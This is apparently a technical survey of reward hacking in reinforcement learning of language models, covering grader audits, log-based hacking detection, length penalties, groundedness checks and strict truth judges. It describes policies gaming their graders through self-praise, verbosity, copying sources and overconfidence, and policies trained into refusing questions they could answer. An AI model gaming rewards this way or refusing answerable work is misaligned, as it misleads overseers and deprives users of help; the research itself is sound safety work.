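A developer could adapt the method of Lyu and colleagues to audit a grader with little computation. They needed 4,000 responses from the starting policy, about 5% of what it writes during one training run, and tested the judge on 471 problems. For a helpfulness grader, a developer could count how often a suspect feature, such as praise for the user, appears in the starting policy's answers. The developer could then add the feature to copies of answers that lack it and grade them again to see how many points it earns.

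Such an audit covers only the features that someone thinks to test. A low result also doesn't mean that a feature is safe, because training may take longer than the test assumes. In CHERRL, self-praise took hold only after more than 450 steps.

Repairing one flaw at a time may not help much. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues used a fixed rule to reject one kind of worthless answer, and each time the policy exploited another kind. In the two runs where the rule blocked the flaw that the policy had originally exploited first, exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than before. Using the audit to choose between judges seems better. One of the seven, a verifier called xVerify, showed none of the 14 flaws on more than 0.4% of problems, and the policy never exploited it.

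### Finding the start of hacking in training logs

Wang, Hao and colleagues also built a detection agent, a language model that uses software tools to analyse training logs. It has access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and total score at each step, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late responses to find a feature that has become more common, measures the feature's frequency over time and narrows down the step at which it became established.

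In the six runs with hacking, the detection agent's estimates of when the hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. Most of this error came from the format bias, which spread so gradually that its starting point was unclear. General coding agents based on Claude models also found the hacking each time, but their average errors ranged from 45 to 70 steps. Simpler monitors, which judged a few samples from each checkpoint separately, missed three of the six cases. The best version of the detection agent cost about five cents per run.

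The test favoured the agent because each run contained a single strong bias and the researchers analysed the logs after training had finished. Hacking occurred in all six runs, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm, which could lead a developer to stop a run with no hacking.

A developer who knows when an exploit began can return to an earlier version of the policy, but training from there with the same grader would probably lead to the same exploit. The developer also needs to know the cause, which the agent identified less reliably. One version of the agent dated the start of self-praise in the health answers to within a single training step, but wrongly attributed it to a format template. Correcting how the judge treats formatting would have left its bias towards self-praise in place.

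## Errors in grading length, and what length penalties do

Length is probably the easiest feature of an answer for a policy to change, because adding a paragraph takes no new knowledge. A grader that treats length as a sign of quality will reward the longer answer. Many developers therefore penalise length directly, but a penalty can damage the policy in ways that the usual tests miss.

### How length comes to stand for completeness

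People comparing two answers often prefer the longer one because it covers more of what they asked. If the longer answer wins in 60% of the pairs that a scalar reward model learns from, the model could be right 60% of the time by measuring length alone. The Bradley-Terry formula would then score the longer answer ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41 points higher. Judging completeness is much harder than measuring length because the grader has to work out what is missing, so it may rely on length wherever missing content is difficult to detect.

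Once a policy trains against this grader, length no longer indicates completeness, because an answer can keep getting longer after it covers everything the user needs. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe verbosity as a "survivor feature", one that remains when training compresses many different preferences into one score and that a policy can produce more easily than better reasoning.

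In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues as early evidence that learned rewards correlate with length and that policies trained on them become verbose. One early remedy was to balance the training data by length, but by Lamparth and colleagues' reading, this seems to have made the answers worse. The strength of the bias also depends on the data. In *HelpSteer2*, verbosity ratings hardly correlated with helpfulness.

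### Longer answers that people liked less

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, compared four rewards for open-ended answers. They used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 29,500 prompts, many of them questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Two of the rewards, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, are formulas that measure how similar a response is to a reference answer. The other two came from trained graders:

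- GRM-llama-3B reads the prompt and the response. It learned from 80,000 preference pairs with a Bradley-Terry-style loss.
- PrefBERT compares the response with a reference answer. It has only 150 million parameters and learned from 19,000 answers with quality ratings from 1 to 5.

GRM-llama-3B and PrefBERT output only a scalar score, with no written assessment. The "GRM" in GRM-llama-3B stands for Generalized Reward Model, though it is also a common abbreviation for "generative reward model".

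GPT-4 then rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, the answers to 3,346 test prompts. Four people rated answers to a sample of 150 prompts by the same criteria, without knowing which model had written each answer.

| Reward used in training | Words per answer | LLM judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 194 | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-L | 182 | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| BERTScore | 180 | 3.49 | 3.23 |
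| PrefBERT | 258 | 3.98 | 3.36 |
| GRM-llama-3B | 710 | 3.99 | 2.55 |

The judge rated the policies trained with PrefBERT and GRM-llama-3B almost equally. People rated the GRM-llama-3B policy far lower than the PrefBERT policy, and below the starting model. The judge made this error even though its instructions listed conciseness among the criteria.

With GRM-llama-3B, the reward rose with length until about step 60, when the policy was already writing the maximum of 1,024 tokens. At 710 words, many of its test answers may have reached the same limit and stopped mid-explanation. This could be partly why people disliked them, since raters complained about incomplete answers as well as wordy ones.

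The human evaluation has other weaknesses. The four raters were among the paper's authors, and some of the printed averages are inconsistent. For example, the policy trained with PrefBERT has an overall human score of 3.36, which is lower than its score on each of the three datasets in the test. But it outscored the policy trained with GRM-llama-3B on all three, by 0.75 to 1.25 points, so the main result doesn't depend on the faulty average.

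Training with PrefBERT as the grader raised the share of answers with structured formatting, such as headings and lists, from 29% in the starting model to 81%, compared with 67% with GRM-llama-3B as the grader. The raters often found such answers easier to read, so this may be a real improvement, but it shows that a grader without a strong length bias can still push a policy towards one style.

### Length under a GPT-5 judge

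An LLM judge can also lengthen answers when it supplies the training reward. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model chooses a reward for each prompt. The model can write a program to check mathematics or code, or download a published reward model for conversation. They compared this system with a GPT-5 judge that scored every response and with several other graders, using each to train two 8-billion-parameter policies on a mixture of mathematics, coding, translation and chat.

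| Source of the reward | Kind of grader | Average length, Llama | Average length, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 153 | 1,064 |
| GPT-5 | LLM judge | 203 | 1,462 |
| RLAR | Programs and reward models | 142 | 986 |
| Rewards chosen by the researchers | Programs and scalar models | 77 | 693 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama | Scalar | 147 | 845 |
| Skywork-Critic | Generative | 107 | 692 |

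Feng and colleagues write that training with the GPT-5 judge gave outputs 30% longer than training with RLAR, which relies partly on rule-based rewards. Their table implies a larger difference, with outputs 43 to 48% longer than RLAR's and 33 to 37% longer than those of the starting models.

The extra length did not help on mathematics, where a program compared the final answer with the correct one. The RLAR policies matched or beat the GPT-5 policies on all four mathematics tests. In chat, the GPT-5 policies scored higher, but GPT-5 also graded those answers, so the scores can't show whether users would have wanted the longer answers.

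Skywork-Critic had the opposite effect from GPT-5, making outputs 30 to 35% shorter than those of the starting models. A grader that writes assessments therefore doesn't necessarily make a policy verbose. Developers have to test each grader, because neither its type nor its instructions are enough to predict its effect on length.

### Length control in Nemotron 3 Nano

The growth in response length that NVIDIA saw in *Nemotron 3 Nano* was a different problem. It came mostly from the reasoning, which was not part of the generative reward model's input, so NVIDIA doesn't count it as reward hacking. More reasoning can raise the grade by improving the answer, as it does in mathematics, but the prompts in this stage seldom needed much reasoning.

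To shorten the responses, NVIDIA adjusted the reward according to how each response compared in length with the others in its group. For a response whose reasoning is ℓ tokens long, the first step computes

w = 1 − (ℓ − ℓ_min) / (ℓ_max − ℓ_min)

where ℓ_min and ℓ_max are the shortest and longest reasoning in the group. The shortest gets 1 and the longest gets 0. The second step subtracts the group's average w, so that the adjustments add up to zero. The same two steps, applied to the final answers, give a second value. With w̃ for the values after subtraction, the reward becomes

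R = R_base + 0.5 · w̃_reasoning + 0.5 · w̃_answer

R_base is the reward from the grader's comparisons. The response with the shortest reasoning gets a bonus of 0.5 added to R_base, but only if its R_base reaches the 80th percentile of the group. The response with the shortest final answer gets a separate bonus of 0.5 under the same condition.

The four answers about returning a lamp show the effect. Their base rewards come from the earlier example of circular comparison, and their lengths are invented.

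| Answer | Tokens of reasoning | Tokens of answer | Base reward | Adjustment | Bonus | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 200 | 30 | 5 | +0.35 | +0.5 | 5.85 |
| Padded | 600 | 110 | 4.75 | −0.30 | 0 | 4.45 |
| Inventive | 1,000 | 50 | 2.75 | −0.25 | 0 | 2.50 |
| Refusal | 600 | 10 | 1 | +0.20 | 0 | 1.20 |

For the short answer, w is 1 for the reasoning and 0.8 for the final answer. Subtracting the group averages of 0.5 and 0.6 leaves +0.5 and +0.2, and half their sum is 0.35. The short answer also earns a bonus because it has the shortest reasoning and passes the quality threshold of about 4.85. The refusal has the shortest final answer but fails the threshold, so it earns no bonus.

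Length control raises the short answer's GRPO advantage from +1.00 to +1.32 and lowers the padded answer's from +0.85 to +0.53, so the policy learns a much stronger preference for the short one. The order of the four answers stays the same because the differences in quality are larger than the adjustments.

The method compares responses only with others to the same prompt, so a hard question that needs a long answer carries no penalty for being hard. It has three limitations, however:

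- Only the bonus depends on quality. The refusal still gains 0.2 points for its brevity.
- The adjustment ignores the size of the difference. If all the final answers in a group are between 300 and 304 tokens long, the shortest still gets half a point more than the longest.
- The quality threshold is relative. If every response in a group is poor, the best of them can still earn the bonus.

Subtracting the average w keeps the scale of the rewards steady but doesn't change the advantages, because GRPO already subtracts the group's mean.

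NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training without loss of accuracy. It doesn't say how much of the reduction came from the reasoning and how much from the final answers, or compare the adjustment with the bonus. The result is good evidence that the adjustment and bonus together can shorten responses, but weak evidence about their effect on the text users read.

### A penalty that made a model overconfident

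Lamparth and colleagues found a less welcome effect with a simpler penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar reward model, as the grader. The reward was

R = R_grader − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four times with each value. The table compares the runs with no penalty (λ = 0) to those with the strongest penalty (λ = 8).

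| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | unchanged | unchanged |

The third measure is the chance that the model states more confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that its stated confidence doesn't help tell correct answers from wrong ones. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the change, not reinforcement learning in general.

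The team calls this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting one bias leads the policy to exploit another. A length penalty can also discourage the policy from admitting uncertainty, because doing so takes extra words. With λ at 8, a ten-token phrase such as "I may be wrong about this, but I think" lowers the reward by 0.8 points. Reward models also tend to score confident answers higher, so dropping the phrase can raise the reward both by shortening the answer and by making it sound more confident.

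This explains the rise in confidence better than the loss of accuracy. Writing down related facts first may also help the model answer open questions, and the penalty discourages it from doing so. Choosing an option on MMLU needs very little text, which would fit the unchanged score. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Unlike NVIDIA's, the penalty is absolute. Each extra token lowers the score by the same amount on every prompt, so an answer that is 200 tokens longer than another loses 16 more points. In *Nemotron 3 Nano*, a difference in the length of the final answer can change the adjustment by at most half a point. The two graders use different scales, so these numbers don't show which penalty was stronger. Llama also wrote no separate reasoning, so every token it cut came from the visible answer.

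The experiment therefore doesn't show that NVIDIA's method makes a model overconfident. NVIDIA's report of unchanged accuracy doesn't rule it out either, because accuracy on MMLU also didn't change in the Llama experiment, and NVIDIA's table of final results includes no measure of confidence.

### Why a fixed set of responses cannot reveal the damage

Developers often test a corrected grader on a fixed set of responses to check that it still picks the better answers and has stopped preferring longer ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test can't establish whether the correction will work, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response. The outcome depends on which properties occur together in the policy's own responses, and the fixed set doesn't contain that information.

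The proof uses a grader that adds up three properties, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. The correction removes length from the sum. If the properties follow normal distributions and training has a KL penalty of strength β, the policy's average of either remaining property changes by

−Cov(length, property) / β

compared with training on the uncorrected grader. Cov is again the covariance, here measured in the starting model's responses. The table shows four invented starting models, with β set to 1.

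| Cov(length, confidence) | Cov(length, quality) | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but more confident ones |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same grader, correction and fixed test set, so every score on that test set is the same across rows. The Llama experiment resembles the third row if its shorter answers tended to be more confident and less accurate.

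A developer could instead draw the test responses from the starting model and reweight them to predict what the trained policy will write. This works poorly when training favours responses that the starting model rarely produces, because the sample will contain few of them.

Lamparth and colleagues also tested a published method that adjusts reward scores to remove their correlation with length. On AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the average strength of that correlation across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. These figures pool the responses to all prompts, whereas GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, four of the five models tended to give shorter answers higher scores after the adjustment, and in three of these the new correlation was stronger than the original. When they used the adjusted scores to pick the best of several solutions to school mathematics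 problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one of the models.

### What to measure instead

The remedy is to look at what a policy writes after optimisation. Lamparth and colleagues recommend a short training run or best-of-n sampling with the corrected grader. The developer then does the same with the original grader and compares the results. Their advice includes several further checks:

- Measure length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality, and judge quality with an evaluator that doesn't share the training grader's criteria.
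- Repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families, since the same correction can help one and harm another.
- Report how widely the grader's scores spread before and after the correction. Halving all the scores leaves every ranking unchanged but has the same effect as doubling the KL penalty.
- If quality falls, try weaker versions of the correction. If one of them improves quality, the original was too strong. If none does, length probably carried useful information about quality.

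Sycophancy is on the list because sycophantic responses can be shorter. The team analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a personal conflict. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for differences between models and prompts. A length penalty might therefore encourage sycophancy, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the Llama experiment.

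Few developers run such checks. The team reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found none that reported enough to show it had removed a bias without causing another. None measured confidence in the trained policy's answers, and even a thorough test can't rule out a substitute bias that it doesn't measure.

### Choosing between a score, a penalty and a bonus

A conciseness score suits visible answers when the right length varies widely between requests, because only a grader that reads the request can judge how long the answer should be. However, a grader can misjudge length even when told to consider conciseness, as the GPT-4 judge that rated 710-word answers so highly was. Before using such a score, a developer could pad some good answers, remove necessary details from others, and check that the grader scores the altered answers lower than the originals.

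A length penalty is exact and easy to compute, and it works best on text whose length matters mainly because of the cost of generating it. The clearest example is reasoning that the user doesn't read, provided the developer checks that the answers stay as good. A penalty also suits a fixed length limit, as in the mathematics experiment described earlier, where rewarding only the correct short solutions improved accuracy. For ordinary answers, penalizing every token is the riskiest choice, because it penalizes warnings and admissions of doubt as much as filler. If a developer does this anyway, a small penalty based on length relative to the other responses in the group is probably safer than a large one based on absolute length.

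The quality-gated bonus is the better choice for visible answers when the grader ranks quality well and the aim is to favor the shorter of two good responses. It doesn't reward short bad answers, so it creates less pressure to omit what the user needs. NVIDIA combined it with an ungated adjustment, but a developer worried about lost content could use the bonus alone.

The bonus can't correct a strong length bias in the grader. If the grader gives its highest scores to the longest responses, the shortest response will seldom reach the 80th percentile and receive the bonus. A larger bonus wouldn't help, because short responses would still miss the threshold. In that case, the developer should first correct or replace the grader, then test the change on responses from a newly trained policy.

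## Errors in grading groundedness and truth

A program can measure length exactly, but groundedness and truth need judgement. A grader checks groundedness by comparing an answer with its source, but when it has to grade truth without a source, it relies on what it learned in training. The two kinds of grading produce different errors, and policies learn different behaviors from them.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

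The usual way to grade groundedness is to split an answer into separate claims and check each one against the source. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) describes how this works in RAGAS, a software library for evaluating systems that answer from retrieved documents. A language model lists the claims and decides which follow from the retrieved text, and the score is the fraction that do. The lamp answer with the invented exception makes three claims: customers have 30 days, they need a receipt, and faulty items have 60 days. The shop's rules support two of them, so the score is 0.67.

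If the model that lists the claims misses the exception, the score rises to 1. A claim can also be only partly supported. "You have 30 days and can use any branch" gets one verdict, although the rules may support only its first half. In the audit in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026), a claim passes only if the patient's records support every meaningful detail. One unsupported detail fails the whole claim, so the result depends on how finely the first step divides the text into claims.

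Because the score is an average, a policy can also raise it by adding supported claims instead of removing a false one. Seven more supported claims would raise the lamp answer's score from 0.67 to 0.9 with the invented exception still in place. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured a case of this kind of padding in an environment where they could calculate the true reward exactly. The proxy reward ended at 0.940, while true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

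Even a perfect groundedness check covers only the text that the grader receives. *Automated Call for Action* (2026), which describes a system for screening possible breaches of environmental law, notes that a report can count as faithful even if it cites a legal condition that the system retrieved by mistake.

Groundedness graders can also mishandle admissions of ignorance. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) used RAGAS on questions that the supplied text only partly covered. RAGAS counted "I don't have that information" as unsupported because the text doesn't state it. This is consistent with what RAGAS measures, but using the score as a training reward would penalise the policy for honestly admitting that information is missing.

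### How accurate the checks are

*Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* tested its claim-by-claim procedure by having Claude Opus 4.6 repeat 797 of the procedure's decisions without seeing the original labels. Claude and the procedure agreed on 88.0% of decisions about whether a claim was supported. Because both methods are automated, they could be wrong about the same claims.

Suppose a checker is right about each claim 88% of the time, with independent errors. One answer makes ten supported claims, and another makes nine supported claims and one invented one. The checker scores the first answer higher only 58% of the time, scores the two equally 24% of the time, and scores the second higher 18% of the time. A checker that seems accurate on single claims can therefore give a noisy reward for whole answers.

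*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) compared LLM judges with human labels. Its best judge, based on OpenAI's o3-mini, reached a balanced accuracy of 84% and tended to miss unsupported content. Combining several models did no better than o3-mini alone. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the human labels, since annotators often differed on borderline cases.

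Similar average scores can hide disagreement about individual answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a GPT-5.4 judge and human raters scored a university policy assistant from 0 to 2. Their averages for groundedness were 1.667 and 1.632, but their agreement on individual answers, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.400. For correctness, kappa was 0.144, and the judge gave higher scores than the human raters. GRPO depends on differences between the scores of individual answers, so kappa matters more for training than the averages do.

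The choice of judge also changes the result. When *When the Knowledge Runs Out* replaced its Claude Haiku judge with the stronger Claude Sonnet, the figure for added claims rose from 0.25 to 0.56 for Haiku's answers and from 0.26 to 0.41 for a Llama model's. The Haiku judge was lenient in general and may also have favoured its own answers.

*What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) used four claim checkers as rewards for GRPO on medical questions. It found that whether the policy could learn from a checker depended on the distribution of the checker's outputs during training, not on its accuracy on held-out data. For example, a checker that gives nearly every answer the same score leaves GRPO without advantages to learn from.

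### ContextualJudgeBench and a grader trained for it

ContextualJudgeBench tests whether graders can choose the better of two answers when the choice depends on a supplied text. Its 2,000 pairs cover faithfulness, completeness, conciseness and when to refuse. Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025), in *RAGferee*, collected results for many graders and added scalar reward models they had trained for this purpose. The table shows some of the results, with their largest model in the last row.

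| Grader | Kind | Faithful answers | Faithful summaries | Refusing when the text has no answer | Concise answers | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | LLM judge | 84.4% | 59.2% | 48.4% | 15.3% | 55.3% |
| SFRJudge, 70 billion | generative | 60.8% | 54.8% | 32.4% | 44.7% | 51.4% |
| Skywork v0.2, 8 billion | scalar | 72.8% | 62.8% | 8.0% | 52.5% | 59.4% |
| RAGferee, 24 billion | scalar | 87.2% | 75.6% | 81.6% | 76.5% | 75.2% |

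The scores for the two kinds of grader are not directly comparable. Guessing would score 25% for an LLM judge or generative grader, which reads both answers together and must choose the right one in both orders, but 50% for a scalar model, which scores each answer separately. If o1 is right in both orders for 55.3% of pairs, its accuracy in a single order is between 55 and 78%, a range that includes the RAGferee model's 75.2%.

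The RAGferee model is clearly ahead on refusals and conciseness, where o1's accuracy in a single order could be at most about 74% and 58%, respectively. The Skywork model scores 8.0% on refusals, far worse than guessing. It was trained on general preference data, in which an attempted answer is probably almost always preferred to a refusal. Using it to train a policy would encourage the policy to invent answers when the source lacks them.

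Coman and colleagues changed this with only 4,000 training pairs, built from an existing collection of search questions. When the documents contained an answer, the preferred response addressed the question using only facts from the documents. The rejected response either failed to address the question or used facts from elsewhere. When a necessary document was missing, the preferred response was that no answer was available. They also balanced the pairs across the models that wrote the responses, so that a grader could not succeed by recognising one model's style. DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, labelled the responses, so the graders may have learned its mistakes.

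They also trained the graders on the same pairs without the documents. Overall accuracy fell from 70–76% to 52–57%, close to guessing. The improvement therefore came from comparing responses with sources, not from a general preference for the kind of response DeepSeek-V3 approved. This result is good evidence that suitable preference data can correct a grader's priorities, at least on a fixed benchmark.

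### Policies that copy their source

A policy can raise a groundedness score without becoming more reliable by copying. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied a reward equal to the share of an answer's sentences that the retrieved passages support. A trained 7-billion-parameter checker called MiniCheck estimated the probability of support for each sentence, without writing an assessment. If s_c and s_a are the shares of copied and self-written sentences that have support, and ρ is the share of sentences that are copies, the reward is

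R = s_a + ρ · (s_c − s_a)

In one dataset with human labels, 1.9% of copied sentences lacked support, compared with 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves. If the reward is the fraction of sentences with support, a policy with these rates would raise its reward from 0.878 to 0.981 by copying every sentence instead of none, but the sentences it writes itself would be no more reliable.

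Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward and tested it on ASQA, a set of questions that need answers of several sentences. An empty sentence is one that the checker accepts based on the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The last column shows how well the answers covered the expected facts.

| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected facts |
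|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Plain GRPO produced a nearly perfect reward but much worse answers. Each remedy blocked one easy way to earn reward but pushed the policy toward another, just as a length penalty can replace verbosity with overconfidence. The penalty for copying, for example, led the policy to refuse almost two thirds of the questions.

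Pham and colleagues propose a reward that gives a sentence credit only if it is mostly in the policy's own words, adds something beyond the question and is supported by the passages. They compute a separate advantage for each sentence by comparing that sentence with all the sentences in the group. With ordinary GRPO, a copied sentence in a high-scoring answer becomes more likely along with the rest of the answer. Under their method, a sentence that fails any of the three tests always has the lowest advantage in its group.

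They tested this on four models and five sets of questions. At the median, the share of self-written sentences without support fell by 38%, and the number with support rose by 46%. Human annotators confirmed part of the result for one Llama model, finding that 33.2% of its sentences lacked support before training and 24.8% after. In 75 comparisons, the annotators preferred the new method's answers 22 times and the untrained model's 12 times, and the rest were ties.

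The method doesn't reward refusals, so the policies refused less often, even when the passages contained no answer. In those cases, an LLM judge preferred the untrained model's refusal. The copying test detects only runs of at least five identical words, so a close paraphrase counts as the policy's own writing. The test is also unsuitable where users want exact quotations.

### When the grader has no source

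In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied truth instead of groundedness. Their policies answered short factual questions from memory or said "I don't know". Neither the policies nor the usual judge had a document to consult, so the judge graded answers using its own knowledge.

The experiment consisted of 814 training runs with two policies, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each run used GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions, with a KL penalty. The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one, and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the grader would accept the answer more than half the time. Most of the graders were LLM judges of similar size to the policies. These judges output the probability that an answer was correct, with no written assessment.

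At its ordinary threshold of 0.5, the judge based on Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70 to 80% of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong. A Llama policy trained with this judge never learned to abstain and gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with an answer key. Yue and Vance therefore made the judges stricter. In the strictest setting, a judge accepted only the 35% of answers it scored highest.

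The stricter judge unexpectedly led Llama to stop naming most capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. The 750 questions included 17 about these capitals. Llama answered twelve correctly, but the judge rejected eleven of those answers. For example, it gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the right capital of the Roman Republic, but the threshold was above 98%. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 capitals of former states that it had known and that had not appeared in training, but it still named nearly all the capitals of present-day states.

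Training had made the policy refuse questions it could still answer. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of them.

### Changing only twelve verdicts

The pattern alone doesn't show that the twelve verdicts caused the refusals, because a strict judge also rejects hundreds of other answers. To isolate the effect of the twelve, Yue and Vance stored the rejections of another strict judge, based on a Mistral model, as a fixed list, so that training used no judge. They then set the verdicts on the twelve correct answers by hand and left all the others unchanged. The table shows how many capitals of former states each policy had known but then refused to give on new questions.

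| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 15% |
| Four | 85% | 41% |
| All twelve | 97% | 76% |

They repeated the test with a more lenient list, based on the Qwen judge, that accepted as many answers as the answer key. Llama refused to answer for 5% of these capitals when all twelve answers counted as right and for 90% when all twelve counted as wrong. Its overall abstention rate stayed between 6% and 8% of questions. This is strong evidence that the verdicts caused the refusals.

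The rewards help explain why so few examples are enough. If a grader accepts one of twelve answers about former states, the average reward is 0.08 for answering and 0.5 for abstaining. Because "former state" is easy to recognise from the wording, the policy can learn one rule for all these questions instead of learning to abstain on each separately. The policies also abstained when their judges would have accepted an answer. With the judges at their strictest, Llama refused to give 62 to 95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted.

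A developer who tracked only accuracy and abstention would probably miss this. With two of the judges at the more lenient setting, Llama gave only a third as many wrong answers as at the ordinary threshold, and its reward, recalculated with the true answers, was about the same. But it had stopped naming 42% of the former-state capitals it knew with one judge and 38% with the other. Counting refusals separately for each kind of question would reveal the loss, and an audit before training could look for kinds of correct answer that the judge mostly rejects.

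The effect extended beyond capitals to new questions of the form "In what country is X?" Policies trained with the strict judges refused to answer 83% of the questions that Llama had been nearly certain to answer correctly. The figure was 42% for policies trained with equally strict random rejections and 3% for those trained with the answer key.

### How little of the grader's knowledge reaches the policy

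In Yue and Vance's comparison, training with a grader that knew the right answers did not clearly beat a simple rule for deciding which of an untrained policy's answers to trust. The rule samples 32 answers to each question and abstains on the questions where they agree least, at the same rate as the trained policy. On a scale where 100 means that every answer is right, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below the rule. Those trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge scored 0.3 points above it, and those whose judge saw the reference answer scored 1.0 above, but chance could explain both leads.

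Tracking individual questions gives a similar result. With these three graders, 1.5 to 2.0 answers per hundred changed from wrong to right, and 1.1 to 1.5 changed from right to wrong. Some such changes also occurred with a reward that contained no knowledge of the answers. Subtracting those leaves about one corrected answer per hundred new questions that is due to the grader's knowledge.

The wrong answers that a lenient judge accepted in training had little effect on new questions. A judge accepted wrong answers from the policy it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on the training questions, but only 3 points more often on new ones. Reinforcement learning chooses among answers that the policy already gives, and a verdict about one fact gives no information about another, although a pattern in the verdicts can apply to every question of the same kind.

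These results come from short answers, small policies and two to six runs per setting. Yue and Vance did not test whether such blind spots carry over in open-ended writing. In one attempt on a different refusal task, the judges' rejections were not concentrated in particular categories, so that experiment was inconclusive. The results also don't apply directly to groundedness, because the grader can use a source as evidence about each new answer during training, and the policy can consult the source afterwards.

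### Reference answers, majorities and the policy's own vote

The table compares several graders for the Llama policy on PopQA, the question set that included the capitals. Scores range from 0 to 100, and "I don't know" earns 50.

| Source of the reward | Score on new questions | Known former-state capitals refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 80.7 | – |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 2% |
| Qwen judge, strict | 69.0 | 98% |
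| Qwen judge shown the reference answer | 85.9 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2 | 0% |
| The policy's own majority answer | 82.9 | 11% |

Giving the judge a reference answer removed the blind spot and led to the best score. This is the obvious choice for a developer who has complete reference answers. On another set of questions, grading against the answer key rejected 37 to 39% of right answers because their wording differed. Llama then abstained on 70% of new questions and scored below the untrained model. A judge that reads the reference can accept other wordings, but it may rely on its own knowledge when that conflicts with the reference. A developer should therefore include some deliberately altered references when testing the judge.

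A majority vote of five judges did not help, because the judges shared the same error even though they came from different developers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the three judges it was compared with usually rejected it too. The majority therefore rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, and the two policies lost 85% and 95% of the category.

Using the majority of the policy's own answers as the answer key worked better. Before training, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. This required generating 24,000 short answers once, whereas a judge had to grade up to 30,720 answers in every run. Averaged over both policies and three sets of questions, the method scored only 0.2 points below training with the original answer key.

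The method fails when the policy gives the same wrong answer in most of its samples. On one set of questions, Qwen's answers were right half the time only when 29 of the 32 samples agreed, so a threshold of 20 rewarded many false answers, and the policy scored 3.4 points below the one trained with the answer key. A threshold of 27 closed the gap, but a developer still needs some labelled answers to choose the threshold. The method also works only for answers short enough to match with each other, and agreement among answers doesn't show whether a supplied document supports them.

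### Rewarding a grader for the evidence it cites

The judges in those experiments only had to give a probability. A generative reward model can also be made to justify its verdict, but *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) found that such graders often reach correct verdicts for incorrect reasons, as the earlier work on human comments also found. *E-GenRM* (Sun, Zhao et al., 2026) therefore checks the reasons against evidence during the grader's training.

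Their grader compares two responses from a shopping assistant on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. It writes a list of weighted criteria for the shopper's request, then assesses both responses on each criterion, citing evidence such as product details or earlier messages. A program adds up the scores to decide the winner. The training data came from real shopping histories that a language model had rewritten as conversations. The preferred response was the one that matched what the shopper did next, such as buying a particular product.

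After SFT on assessments from a stronger model, the team trained the grader with GRPO and the reward

R = R_verdict + 0.25 · R_evidence

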